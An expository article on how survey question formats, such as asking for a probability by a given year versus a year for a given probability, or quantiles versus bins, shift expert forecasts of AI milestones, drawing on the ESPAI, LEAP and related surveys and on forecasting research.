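# How question format changes forecasts of AI progress and risk

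## Questions about events, dates and quantities, and how their answers should agree

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). The researchers' forecasts gave a 50% chance of this within 17 years in one question format and within 34 years in the other.

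Forecasts like these inform arguments about AI policy, investment and safety research. Nobody has an established method for making them well, and Grace and colleagues treat expert opinion as one noisy source among several, alongside extrapolated trends and economic models. Readers therefore need to know how much of a forecast reflects the forecaster's beliefs and how much reflects the way the question was asked. The first step is to work out which questions logically require matching answers, since this can't be judged by whether the questions look alike.

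Much of the evidence comes from three projects. One is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the source of the two dates above. The research group AI Impacts runs it among people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. After an earlier round in 2016, the survey had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023.

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and surveys its members about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three surveys, which drew 339 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in past forecasting contests) and 1,400 members of the public.

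The same institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June through October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, by Bridget Williams's count. They worked through 172 questions on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats to humanity, 38 of which had known outcomes by the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong ...?*

### The formats

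An event question asks whether something will happen by a stated time, and the answer is a probability, such as a 30% chance by 2030. A date question asks when something will happen. In a spring 2026 survey, LEAP's panelists forecast when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. A quantity question asks for the value of a measured number at a stated time. In the same survey, panelists used the same measure to forecast how long a task a model could manage at that success rate by the end of 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

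A single year or score leaves out how sure the forecaster is, so careful surveys try to elicit the whole cumulative distribution. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) defines this as a curve that gives, for each possible value, the probability that the quantity will be at or below it. For a date, the curve gives the probability that the event will have happened by each year.

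Reading the curve in the other direction gives quantiles. The 25% quantile, or 25th percentile, is the value that the truth has a 25% chance of falling below. If F is the cumulative distribution, the quantile q for a probability α satisfies F(q) = α. The median is the 50% quantile. Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, describes finding it by asking the expert for the value at which a result above and a result below would be equally surprising.

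Respondents cannot write down an entire curve, so surveys ask for a few points on it. Each point pairs a value with a probability. The survey gives one and the respondent fills in the other.

| | Question about a date | Question about a quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Values given, probabilities asked | Fixed-years format: "How likely is it by 2030? By 2040?" | Thresholds or bins: "How likely is a score of at least 80? A score between 60 and 80?" |
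| Probabilities given, values asked | Fixed-probabilities format: "By which year is it 10% likely? 50%?" | Quantile question: "Which score has a 25% chance that the result falls below it?" |

In ESPAI, fixed-years questions usually use points 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and fixed-probabilities questions use 10%, 50% and 90%. LEAP respondents typically give the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles of a quantity. A fixed-years question is much like a threshold question, since the respondent judges how likely a given outcome is. A fixed-probabilities question is similarly like a quantile question, since the respondent has to find the value that fits a given probability. The older literature on expert judgment makes the same distinction without reference to AI. Kiefer separates "eliciting probabilities for given events" from "eliciting events for given probabilities", and *A Comparison of Two Probability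 Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) calls the two approaches fixed variable values and fixed probability.

The distinction matters when a survey pays for accuracy. Suppose an expert states the probability that a score will end at or below 80, and receives a payment that depends on both the stated probability and whether the score does so. With well-chosen payments, an expert who cares only about the average payout does best by stating an honest probability. Now suppose the survey fixes the probability and the expert chooses the threshold instead. The two possible payments then no longer depend on the expert's answer, and Kiefer shows that the expert does best by moving the threshold to one end of the scale, which makes the better-paid outcome certain.

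A scoring rule that works for quantiles penalizes an answer by its distance from the truth. For the 75% quantile, the penalty is 0.75 points for every unit by which the truth exceeds the answer and 0.25 points for every unit by which it falls short. The expected penalty is lowest when the answer has a 75% chance of being above the truth.

LEAP also uses point estimates, where the respondent gives a single number for a quantity. This format is the easiest to answer but the hardest to interpret, because the number could be the respondent's median or average. For example, a forecaster who sees a 25% chance that a quantity will be 80 and a 75% chance that it will be 20 has a median of 20 and an average of 35, and could reasonably give either in reply to "how high will it be?"

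### One event, three questions

Take a quantity that never falls, such as the best score that any AI model has ever achieved on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems). LEAP's question about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, is of this type, because it concerns the highest accuracy achieved by each date. Write M(t) for the record at the end of year t, and T(x) for the year in which the record first reaches x. Then

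M(t) ≥ x exactly when T(x) ≤ t.

The argument has two halves. If the record stands at 90 or more at the end of 2030, it must have first reached 90 in 2030 or before. And if it first reached 90 in 2028, it is still at least 90 at the end of 2030, because a record cannot drop. "The record is at least 90 by the end of 2030", "the date of reaching 90 is 2030 or earlier" and "the value at the end of 2030 is at least 90" are three descriptions of one event, and a coherent forecaster gives them one probability:

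P(M(t) ≥ x) = P(T(x) ≤ t).

An event question therefore gives a single point, the probability for one score and one year. Date questions give a curve through that point by holding the score fixed and varying the year, and quantity questions give another by holding the year fixed and varying the score.

This table shows an invented forecaster's forecasts for an invented benchmark scored from 0 to 100. Each entry is the probability that the record will be at least the score on the left by the end of the year at the top.

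| Record at least | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75% | 90% | 95% | 97% |
| 60 | 50% | 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 80 | 25% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 90 | 10% | 25% | 50% | 65% |

The answer to the event question "Will the record be at least 90 by the end of 2030?" is 25%. The bottom row gives the answer to the date question of when the record will reach 90, with a 25% quantile of 2030 and a median of 2032. The second column of probabilities gives the answer to the quantity question of what the record will be in 2030. A 25% chance of 90 or more means a 75% chance of a lower score, so 90 is the 75% quantile for that year. (On a fine scale, the chance of landing on exactly 90 is small enough to ignore.) The median is 80 and the 25% quantile is 60.

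The reversal in that column is easy to miss. The same 25% entry is a low quantile of the date but a high quantile of the score, because an early date and a high score both mean fast progress. Comparing a panel's 25th percentile date with its 25th percentile score therefore pairs the fast-progress end of one question with the slow-progress end of the other.

The probability of a bin is the difference between the probabilities in the same column for its two endpoints. For example, the chance that the 2030 record lands between 60 and 80 is 75% minus 50%, or 25%.

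For the table to be coherent, probabilities cannot fall along a row, because more time never makes a record less likely, and they cannot rise down a column, because a higher score is never easier to reach. If the same forecaster separately gave 2038 as the median year for reaching 90, that would contradict the 50% under 2032. The forecaster would have to revise one of the two answers, but logic alone cannot determine which.

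One event answer leaves nearly everything else about the forecast open. A 25% chance by 2030 is equally consistent with a median date of 2032, as in this example, and a median of 2060. Converting a single event answer into a date requires assuming the rest of the curve.

All of this depends on the quantity never falling. Annual private investment in AI, also covered by LEAP, could pass $260 billion in 2028 and fall back below it by 2030. The probability that investment passes $260 billion in some year up to 2030 must therefore be at least as high as the probability that it is above $260 billion in 2030, and may be much higher. If two forecasters treat these probabilities as the same, they may appear to disagree when they don't.

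### Dates that may never come

A cumulative distribution for a test score always reaches 100%, because the score will have some value, but one for the date of an event can level off below 100%, because the event may never happen. If some of a benchmark's problems have faulty answer keys, for example, a forecaster might give a perfect score a 30% chance by 2035, a 55% chance by 2060, and never more than 60%. This forecaster has a median date but no 75% quantile, so the correct answer to "by which year is it 75% likely?" is that there is no such year.

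LEAP dealt with this in its spring 2026 survey by splitting the question. Panelists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists then gave a year, assuming the panel does come to agree. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert's probability was 80%. Given that it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

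Treat those medians as one person's answers and the unconditional curve follows by multiplication:

- by 2039, 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050, 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065, 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

Even odds overall require the conditional curve to reach 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%, which happens about halfway between 2050 and 2065. So the unconditional median falls around 2057, and the 90% quantile does not exist before 2100. The institute's heading for this result gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which a hurried reader will take to mean a 50% chance by that year. The arithmetic gives 40%. (The calculation is only illustrative, since medians taken across a panel need not belong to any one member of it.)

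The fixed-probabilities format asks for the year by which an event is 90% likely, which leaves respondents no natural way to say that it may never happen. The analysis can also remove this doubt. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves, to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so the fitted curve implies that the event will happen, even if the respondent believes it may not.

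### Framing effects and differences in meaning

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by asking the same question in a different way. Psychologists sometimes reserve the term for the effect of presenting information in a positive or negative light, but people who survey AI experts use the wider sense.

To show a format effect, a survey needs a split ballot. NORC's *An Alternative Approach to Testing Survey Questions* (2024) describes dividing the sample at random into two halves and showing each half a different version. If respondents chose their own version, or if two surveys reached different groups of people, a gap in the answers might only reflect who was answering. If everyone is asked both versions, people who notice the connection can adjust the second answer to match the first. With random halves, differences between the groups are effects of the version plus some random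 noise, according to EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*. The groups therefore also have to be large enough to distinguish the effect from the noise. ESPAI randomly gave half its respondents the fixed-years format and half the fixed-probabilities format, and kept each person in one format throughout to avoid confusion.

Random assignment can show that the version of a question caused a gap in answers, but not that the two versions mean the same thing. In January 2019 the Pew Research Center asked a random half of its respondents about the availability of jobs in their area and the other half about the availability of good jobs. The answers differed, as they should have, because a town can have plenty of jobs but few good ones. Calling that difference a framing effect would wrongly suggest that someone had made a mistake.

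The forum writer titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* that the probability of rapid AI progress is different from the share of panelists who will later describe progress as rapid. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to call progress rapid if it happens and 20% to do so if it does not. The expected share is then 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35%, so a 25% probability and a 35% share are consistent answers.

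A question passes what Staël von Holstein and Matheson call the clairvoyance test if a clairvoyant could answer it with a single number without first asking what it means. "When will AI reach human level?" fails this test. Two questions that both pass can be compared properly, because it is clear whether the answer to one determines the answer to the other.

ESPAI's two broadest questions are a harder case. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions tell respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. The years by which respondents gave HLMI and FAOL a 50%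 chance of arriving were still about 70 years apart. Grace and colleagues would count that as a framing effect only insofar as the two terms refer to the same event. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues call the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable.

The two date formats leave no such room. Both describe the same milestone in the same words, and the answers to both are points on the same cumulative distribution. They differ only in whether the respondent fills in the year or the probability.

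## Dates: a probability for a given year, or a year for a given probability

In the 2022 ESPAI, half the respondents estimated how many years it would be until HLMI was 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist, and the other half estimated how likely it was to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years (AI Impacts, 2022). In all three rounds of the survey, in 2016, 2022 and 2023, respondents who gave probabilities put HLMI later than those who gave years.

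### Three rounds of ESPAI

Before the first round, the researchers tested their questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and most of the questions drew later forecasts in the fixed-years format. The 352 AI researchers who took the 2016 survey followed the same pattern. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the median answer for when HLMI would be 50% likely was 40 years, but the median answer for how likely HLMI was within 40 years was 30%. AI Impacts describes this evidence as modest in *Chance date bias* and adds that it had not seen the effect anywhere else.

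Grace and colleagues found the effect again in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 round was by far the largest, with 1,714 people answering about HLMI and 774 about FAOL. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, analysed the raw 2023 answers, before any curve fitting. The table shows the medians of those answers beside the medians from 2016.

| Event and round | 10% likely within | 50% likely within | 90% likely within | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Chance within 40 or 50 years |
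|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2016 | 15 years | 40 years | 100 years | 1% | 10% | 30% (40 years) |
| HLMI, 2023 | 5 years | 20 years | 50 years | 10% | 30% | 50% (40 years) |
| FAOL, 2016 | 50 years | 90 years | 200 years | 0% | 0.01% | 3% (50 years) |
| FAOL, 2023 | 40 years | 70 years | 100 years | 0% | 2% | 10% (50 years) |

(The HLMI question offers 40 years where the others offer 50 because of a typo in 2016. The later rounds kept it so that the results would stay comparable.)

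In 2023, the fixed-probabilities half thought HLMI was 50% likely within 20 years. The fixed-years half thought it was 30% likely by then and did not reach 50% until 40 years. Comparing the FAOL answers requires interpolation. The fixed-probabilities half gave FAOL a 10% chance within 40 years and a 50% chance within 70. A straight line between those points gives about 23% at 50 years, where the fixed-years half gave 10%.

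The gap also appears for jobs that respondents expected to be automated much sooner. In 2023, the fixed-years half gave a median 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's work by 2043. In the fixed-probabilities half, 2043 was the 85th percentile answer to the 50% question, so most people there expected a 50% chance well before then. The fixed-years half gave a median 90% chance by 2073, and Adamczewski notes that 2073 is much later than even the 85th percentile answer to the 90% question.

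These numbers are too old to use as current timelines. They date from October 2023, and the combined forecast for HLMI had moved 13 years closer in the year before that. They are still good evidence of how question format affects forecasts, because the survey assigned question versions to respondents at random.

Grace and colleagues' figures for HLMI, 17 years and 34 years, are somewhat earlier than the 20 and 40 in the table. The table shows the median answer to one question, whereas they fitted a curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. Extreme views affect averages much more than medians. In the fixed-years half, the mean chance of HLMI was 34.7% within 20 years and 54.6% within 40, and a straight line between the two crosses 50% after about 35 years, close to their figure of 34.

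Something similar happens in the fixed-probabilities half. The 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile answers to each question can be treated as the answers of three imaginary respondents. Their years for 10%, 50% and 90% are 2, 7 and 15 for the most optimistic, 5, 20 and 50 for the middle one, and 20, 50 and 100 for the most sceptical. After 20 years their probabilities are over 90%, 50% and 10%, so the average is above 50% and must have passed 50% before year 20, although the middle respondent's answer is exactly 20. By either summary, the fixed-years date is about twice as far away as the fixed-probabilities date.

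A separate survey supports the ESPAI result. In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). In a regression that controlled for respondents' backgrounds, the fixed-probabilities format made timelines 57% shorter, which would reduce a 40-year timeline to 17 years. Two members of the team had also worked on the 2016 ESPAI and the questions were similar, so this is closer to a replication than an independent test.

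### Where on the curve the gap lies

"Later" is a slightly misleading description of the effect. The 2016 round also asked about 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry and transcribing speech, and AI Impacts published the medians for each in both formats. Wherever the median fixed-probabilities answer is 10, 20 or 50 years, readers can compare it with the median probability the other half of respondents gave for the same date.

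| Median in the fixed-probabilities half | Number of tasks | Medians in the fixed-years half for the same date |
|---|---|---|
| 50% likely within 10 years | 15 | Typically 50%: lower for 7 tasks, equal for 5, higher for 3 |
| 90% likely within 10, 20 or 50 years | 16 | Typically 61%: lower for 14 tasks, higher for 2 |

The two groups' forecasts were fairly close at a 50% chance but far apart at near-certainty. Levermore (2023) objected that the effect was less consistent than AI Impacts had suggested. In a sample of ten of the tasks, the fixed-years format gave later forecasts for five, the same for three and earlier for two. One of the five seems to be misclassified, because the fixed-years group gave speech transcription a 65% chance within ten years, against 50% in the other format. The count should be four later, three the same and three earlier, which strengthens the objection, at least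 for probabilities near 50%.

The two formats gave different results at high probabilities. In the fixed-probabilities half, nine of the 32 tasks had a median of ten years or less for a 90% chance. In the fixed-years half, only one of those nine, playing the video game Angry Birds, reached 90% for ten years, and the typical figure was 50%.

For narrow tasks, asking for probabilities at fixed years mainly produces a flatter curve, with more of the probability far in the future. For HLMI, the curve is flatter and also later at every point where the two formats can be compared.

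### A survey in which the medians agreed

The best counterexample comes from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system with subjective experience would exist. They defined subjective experience as having a first-person view of the world, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure or pain. Each respondent got one of the two date formats.

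| Median answers | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by | Chance it exists in 2024 | Chance by 2034 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 | 1% | 25% | 70% |
| Public | 2030 | 2050 | 2075 | 5% | 30% | 60% |

Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers and found no significant difference between formats in the resulting median years (p = .882). If the format made no difference, random assignment would produce a gap at least this large 88% of the time. With this many respondents, a doubling like the one seen for HLMI would probably have shown up.

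But a test of medians compares only the middle of the curves, and the raw answers differ at both ends. Researchers gave a 70% chance by 2100 in the fixed-years format, but put the 90% point at 2100 in the fixed-probabilities format. Members of the public gave 60% by 2100, but named 2075 as the year by which it would be 90% likely. For 2034, the fixed-years format instead produced the higher probability among researchers. They gave 25%, while the fixed-probabilities answers imply roughly 18% if the probability rises in a straight line from 10% in 2030 to 50% in 2050. A flat curve and a steep one can share a median, so this result fits the pattern for narrow tasks better than it first appears to.

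The middle of the fixed-years curve is also mostly guesswork, because those respondents gave no answer for any year between 2034 and 2100. A straight line from 25% in 2034 to 70% in 2100 reaches 50% in about 2071, but a curve that climbs quickly and then levels off reaches 50% much earlier. The agreement at the median therefore depends partly on the shape of the curve that the analysts' procedure fitted between those two years.

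### What might cause it

Dreksler and colleagues suggest that one cause is that their fixed-probabilities respondents could not answer "never". In a separate question in the same survey, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience. At least half the public sample therefore could not coherently name a year by which AI is 90% likely to have it. The median researcher gave a 10% chance of "never", so that researcher's probability could not coherently exceed 90% for any year.

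This explanation works well for subjective experience and poorly for ESPAI. ESPAI respondents typed their answers, and Grace and colleagues recorded replies such as "never" or "infinity" as 100,000,000 years. In Adamczewski's table, the mean answer for when HLMI will be 90% likely is about 457,000 years, so fewer than one respondent in 200 can have given such a reply. Some may have thought HLMI would never become 90% likely and typed a large number instead. But the two formats also disagreed about phone banking in the 2016 survey, where hardly anyone can have thought it impossible, since the half asked about fixed years gave it a 99% chance within 50 years. That half gave it only a 40% chance within ten years, while the half asked about fixed probabilities said it would be 90% likely by then.

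Respondents may be reluctant to state high probabilities. Writing down 90% may feel like a bigger commitment than giving a year for a 90% that the survey supplies. This predicts that the gap between the formats grows at higher probabilities, as it does for the narrow tasks. But the same people gave 99% for 50 years, and in 2023 more than a quarter of the fixed-years half gave retail sales a 100% chance by 2073, so any reluctance must be specific to dates that feel close. It also can't explain the gap at low probabilities. In 2023 the fixed-years half put a 10% chance of HLMI at 10 years, while the other half put it at 5.

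Respondents asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years may take those years as a sensible range and give probabilities that climb from one to the next. For the task of sorting images of unfamiliar objects into classes, respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years gave medians of 2 years for 10%, 4.5 for 50% and 6.5 for 90%. Anyone with those beliefs should give a probability above 90% for all three fixed years, but the medians from respondents asked about those years were 50% at 10 years, 75% at 20 and 99% at 50.

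The fixed-probabilities format has its own cues. For 13 of the 32 tasks, its medians were 5 years, 10 years, and either 15 or 20 years. These tasks included composing a Top 40 song, assembling Lego and outrunning the fastest humans over five kilometers, and careful thought about each seems unlikely to lead to the same few numbers. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a problem of that difficulty, whatever the current year. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for these milestones moved three years later, half the time that had passed.

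Cues seem the most promising explanation for the narrow tasks, but ESPAI can't confirm it because all three rounds offered the same years for each question. Randomly giving some respondents 5, 10 and 20 years and others 20, 50 and 100 would be an easy way to test it. If beliefs alone determine the answers, both groups should give the same probability for 20 years.

People may round their probabilities, and may answer 50% when they have no idea. Evidence for this comes from another field, research on how long people expect to live. *Die-by framing both lengthens and shortens life* (Comerford and Robinson, 2017) describes the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey that asks people for their chance of living to 75. In 2006, 43% of the answers were exactly 0%, 50% or 100%. Only 37% of the people who answered 50% then said they considered the two outcomes equally likely. Earlier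 research suggests that some of the others meant they had no idea.

People probably have the same habit when they answer fixed-years questions about AI, which would flatten the curve by pulling both high and low probabilities toward 50%. That fits the subjective-experience survey, where the fixed-years answers are higher than the fixed-probabilities answers at the start and lower at the end. It doesn't fit HLMI, where the fixed-years answers are lower at the start as well as the end.

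Some respondents may divide 100% among the three periods when they should give a running total. Someone who sees a 20% chance within 10 years, a further 30% in the next 10 and the remaining 50% after that would write 20, 30 and 50. The correct entries are 20, 50 and 100, so the mistake makes the forecast look much later. In 2023 Grace and colleagues discarded sets of answers in which the probability fell over time, which 196 participants had given at least once. Only 7 of those 196 had also given fixed-years answers that added up to exactly 100%. The error looks rare, but they describe checking for such totals only among people who had given falling probabilities.

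### "Live to" and "die by"

In the life-expectancy studies, the formats disagree even though people have much better information about lifespans than about HLMI. The lack of a "never" answer can't explain the disagreement, because everybody dies. Comerford and Robinson cite work by Wu, Stevens and Thorp, who found "very low consistency" between the life expectancy implied by people's probabilities and the age people gave when asked directly.

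The effect of wording can also reverse with the question format. In earlier experiments, people gave either their chance of living to a certain age or their chance of dying by it, and the "die by" answers implied lives 8.6 years shorter. Comerford and Robinson randomly assigned 417 British residents to one of these wordings and one of two formats. Some gave probabilities for ages 65, 75, 85 and 95, and others gave a single age. "Die by" implied lives six years shorter than "live to" when people gave probabilities, but three years longer when they gave an age. A second study, with a representative sample of 2,000 Britons, asked only for an age, and "die by" again led to longer estimates.

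They offer several reasons why probabilities might behave this way. One is that people may overstate every probability. Suppose they add five points to each, and someone's real chance of reaching 85 is 15%. This person would report a 20% chance of living to 85 and a 90% chance of dying before then, which leaves only a 10% chance of living. Another is that asking about an outcome brings to mind reasons to expect it.

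Applied to AI, both reasons imply the opposite of what ESPAI found. Its fixed-years question asks for the chance that the event will happen, as "die by" does, so by analogy it should make HLMI seem closer, yet it produced later dates. Asking for the chance that HLMI will still *not* exist in 20 years might therefore push the date back further and widen the gap. The analogy is loose, since people have feelings about their own deaths that they presumably lack about retail automation. Still, the size and even the direction of a wording effect depended on the format, so a gap measured with one wording may not carry over to another.

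None of these causes explains all the results. The lack of a "never" option accounts for much of the result for the most distant dates in the subjective-experience survey, and the idea that respondents take cues from the numbers offered fits the narrow tasks best. For HLMI, where the gap is largest and matters most, no explanation has much direct support.

### Which format is more accurate?

Grace and colleagues say they do not know which format is more accurate, and combine the two with equal weight. A few people have tried to find out by grading the 2016 answers on narrow tasks.

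Levermore's attempt, from early 2023, used only the fixed-probabilities answers, because none of the dates in the other format had arrived. The survey counted a task as feasible if a leading lab could achieve it in less than a year, so Levermore compared the tasks AI had publicly achieved by February 2023 with the forecasts for a year earlier, 5.5 years after the survey. Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks, while the experts' answers implied about 9.

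The experts' Brier score was 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Making every forecast timeline 1.5 times as long worsened the score to about 0.27, and shortening them all by the same factor gave 0.29. Levermore concluded that the experts had been fairly accurate.

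The score is less impressive than it looks. A forecaster who gave all 32 tasks a 31% chance, the share that came true, would have scored 0.215. Nobody could have known that share in 2016, though, and shuffling the experts' forecasts among the tasks produced a worse score of 0.31, so the experts did have some idea which tasks were easier. The method was also crude. Levermore rounded each forecast down to the last 10%, 50% or 90% mark that had passed. As a result, six tasks that AI had achieved, including writing simple Python code, were scored as 10% forecasts, and they account for about 70% of the total penalty.

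A rough version of the same test is possible for the fixed-years answers. Assume that a task with probability p of arriving within ten years has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. Its chance of arriving within 5.5 years is then 1 − (1 − p)^0.55, which turns a 50% chance within ten years into 32%. Scored against Levermore's verdicts, the fixed-years medians get 0.20, and they also get 0.20 if the probability instead rises in a straight line over the ten years. The fixed-probabilities answers get 0.22 with straight lines between their three points, so the two formats are practically tied over the first five and a half years.

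Alexander's grading shows that one survey round can't settle much. The 2016 experts' median dates were too early about as often as they were too late. When the 2022 panel answered the same questions, nine events came earlier than its median dates and none came later. The panel had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. Some had already happened when the survey went out. A program had beaten top poker players in 2019, for example, but the 2022 panel expected that milestone in 2027. The question format was the same in both rounds, but progress had sped up and people were still placing milestones a similar number of years ahead.

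Early grading tends to favor whichever format gives earlier answers if it checks only dates that have passed or only events that have occurred. In 2023, for example, a forecast of 2026 could already have proved too late, if the task was done, but it could not yet have proved too early. Levermore avoided this bias by scoring all 32 tasks at one cutoff. That still tests only the first few years of each curve, and the formats disagree most about the later ones. Levermore found no evidence either way on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades.

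A fair comparison would start with ESPAI's existing random halves and score both on the same events at the same dates, including events that have not happened. It would use each person's whole curve, without rounding, and judges who don't know which format produced each forecast. The questions should ask whether something has happened, which Levermore notes is easier to grade than whether it is feasible. The events also shouldn't all depend on one breakthrough. In Alexander's account, the judges ruled that ChatGPT satisfied five milestones at once, so the 32 tasks provide much less evidence than 32 independent events would.

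The 2016 survey ran from early May to late June of that year, so its ten-year forecasts came due in mid-2026 and can now be graded. The ones to grade first cover the nine tasks to which the fixed-probabilities half of respondents gave at least a 90% chance and the other half typically gave 50%. Levermore and Alexander agree that AI had achieved four of these by early 2023. A fifth, Angry Birds, does little to separate the formats because both gave about the same answer. The other four are phone banking, laundry, StarCraft, and beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of play. If the median forecasts are compared by Brier score, the fixed-probabilities half scores better if at least three of those four were feasible in time, and worse if one or none was. If two were, the result depends on which two, though with most pairs the fixed-probabilities half still scores better.

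That would show which format does better on narrow tasks over ten years. HLMI will be much less informative. In 2023 the fixed-probabilities half gave it a 50% chance by 2043 and the fixed-years half gave it 30%, and the outcome of a single event provides little evidence about which forecast was better.

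## Quantities: quantiles, ranges, or probabilities of thresholds

Survey questions about quantities, like those about dates, can fix the values and ask for probabilities, or fix the probabilities and ask for values. Psychologists and economists have compared these approaches in controlled experiments, none of them about AI. Participants forecast exchange rates and stock prices, guessed hotel prices or answered general-knowledge questions. Researchers can look up the answers, so the experiments can measure accuracy as well as disagreement.

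### Five quantiles or five bins

Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (2024), recruited 1,147 people online. One question asked for the closing value of the US dollar in Russian rubles on May 31, 2024. In the quantile format, participants typed five values, which they judged the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling at or below. In the bin format, they divided 100% among five bins: below 80, 80 to 85, 85 to 90, 90 to 95, and 95 or more. All five researchers have ties to the Forecasting Research Institute, which later used quantiles in LEAP.

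The team used five sets of six questions. Each participant answered two of the sets in the first forecasting survey and again in the last, with the formats swapped, so everyone answered those questions in both formats. They answered the other three sets in the surveys in between.

The main result is how consistently each format separates good forecasters from bad ones. If a score measures skill, people who do well on some of the six questions should tend to do well on the rest. Cronbach's alpha measures this tendency. It is near 0 when the questions have nothing in common and near 1 when people rank in almost the same order on all of them.

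| Set of questions | Quantiles, first survey | Quantiles, last survey | Bins, first survey | Bins, last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | .66 | .73 | .06 | .11 |
| B | .54 | .68 | .45 | .55 |
| C | .60 | .66 | .50 | .53 |
| D | .71 | .66 | .25 | .20 |
| E | .66 | .76 | .42 | .56 |

Quantiles did better than bins in all ten comparisons, by .09 to .62. People's accuracy was also steadier over time with quantiles. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last surveys was .58 for quantiles and .26 for bins, so accuracy in one survey accounts for 34% of the variation in the other with quantiles and 7% with bins. When Zhu and colleagues used the three middle surveys to predict accuracy in the other two, they explained 66% of the variation for quantiles and 17% for bins. They recommend quantiles especially for spotting talented forecasters.

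None of this shows that the quantile answers were more accurate, because the team scored the two formats by different rules. It penalized quantiles based on their distance from the outcome, as LEAP does. It scored bins with an ordinal Brier score, which averages, across the boundaries between bins, the squared difference between the probability placed below the boundary and the result (1 if the outcome fell below it, 0 if not).

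Suppose a careful forecaster assigns probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% to the ruble bins, and a rash one puts 100% on the top bin. If the dollar closes at 87 rubles, the careful forecaster scores 0.05 and the rash one 0.5, where lower is better. If it closes at 120, the careful forecaster scores 0.35 and the rash one gets 0, the best possible score. The rash forecaster would also get 0 if it closed at 96, because the score doesn't depend on where in the top bin the outcome falls.

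In simulated data, Zhu and colleagues found that bin scores bunched together when outcomes landed where people expected. When outcomes landed far from expectations, only poor forecasters with extreme probabilities could get a perfect score. Some of the advantage of quantiles may therefore come from the scoring rule rather than the answers themselves.

A fairer test of accuracy would convert both sets of answers into full cumulative distributions and score them with the continuous ranked probability score. An analyst can calculate this score by adding up either squared errors over every possible threshold or quantile penalties over every probability. The two totals differ only by a constant factor, so the score favors neither format.

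The quantile format also confused some people. Their five numbers should have risen from the 5% box to the 95% box, but some people's numbers fell, and others' rose and then fell like a bell curve. Those people were probably entering how likely the outcomes were instead of the outcomes themselves. The preprint of *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* reports more errors and signs of confusion with quantiles than with bins. LEAP's survey software rejects quantiles that are out of order, and Murphy and colleagues remove any that respondents create by editing their answers afterwards. Their corrections together affect less than 1% of forecasts. These checks can't detect someone who types five rising numbers without understanding what they mean.

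Researchers can also elicit quantiles without mentioning probability. Eyting and Schmidt (2020), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, asked laboratory participants for several guesses at the same number, with different penalties for guessing too high and too low. They compare this to estimating how long a project will take. Someone might say 10 days, but 12 if finishing late is worse than finishing early, and 8 if finishing early is worse. If the penalty for each day late is three times the penalty for each day early, the best answer is the 75% quantile.

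People who made several guesses took less time than those who filled in bins, found the task easier, and gave answers that better matched a decision they made later. Neither method was more accurate on every measure across the five quantities, but the guesses were more accurate when participants had received different information and so held different beliefs.

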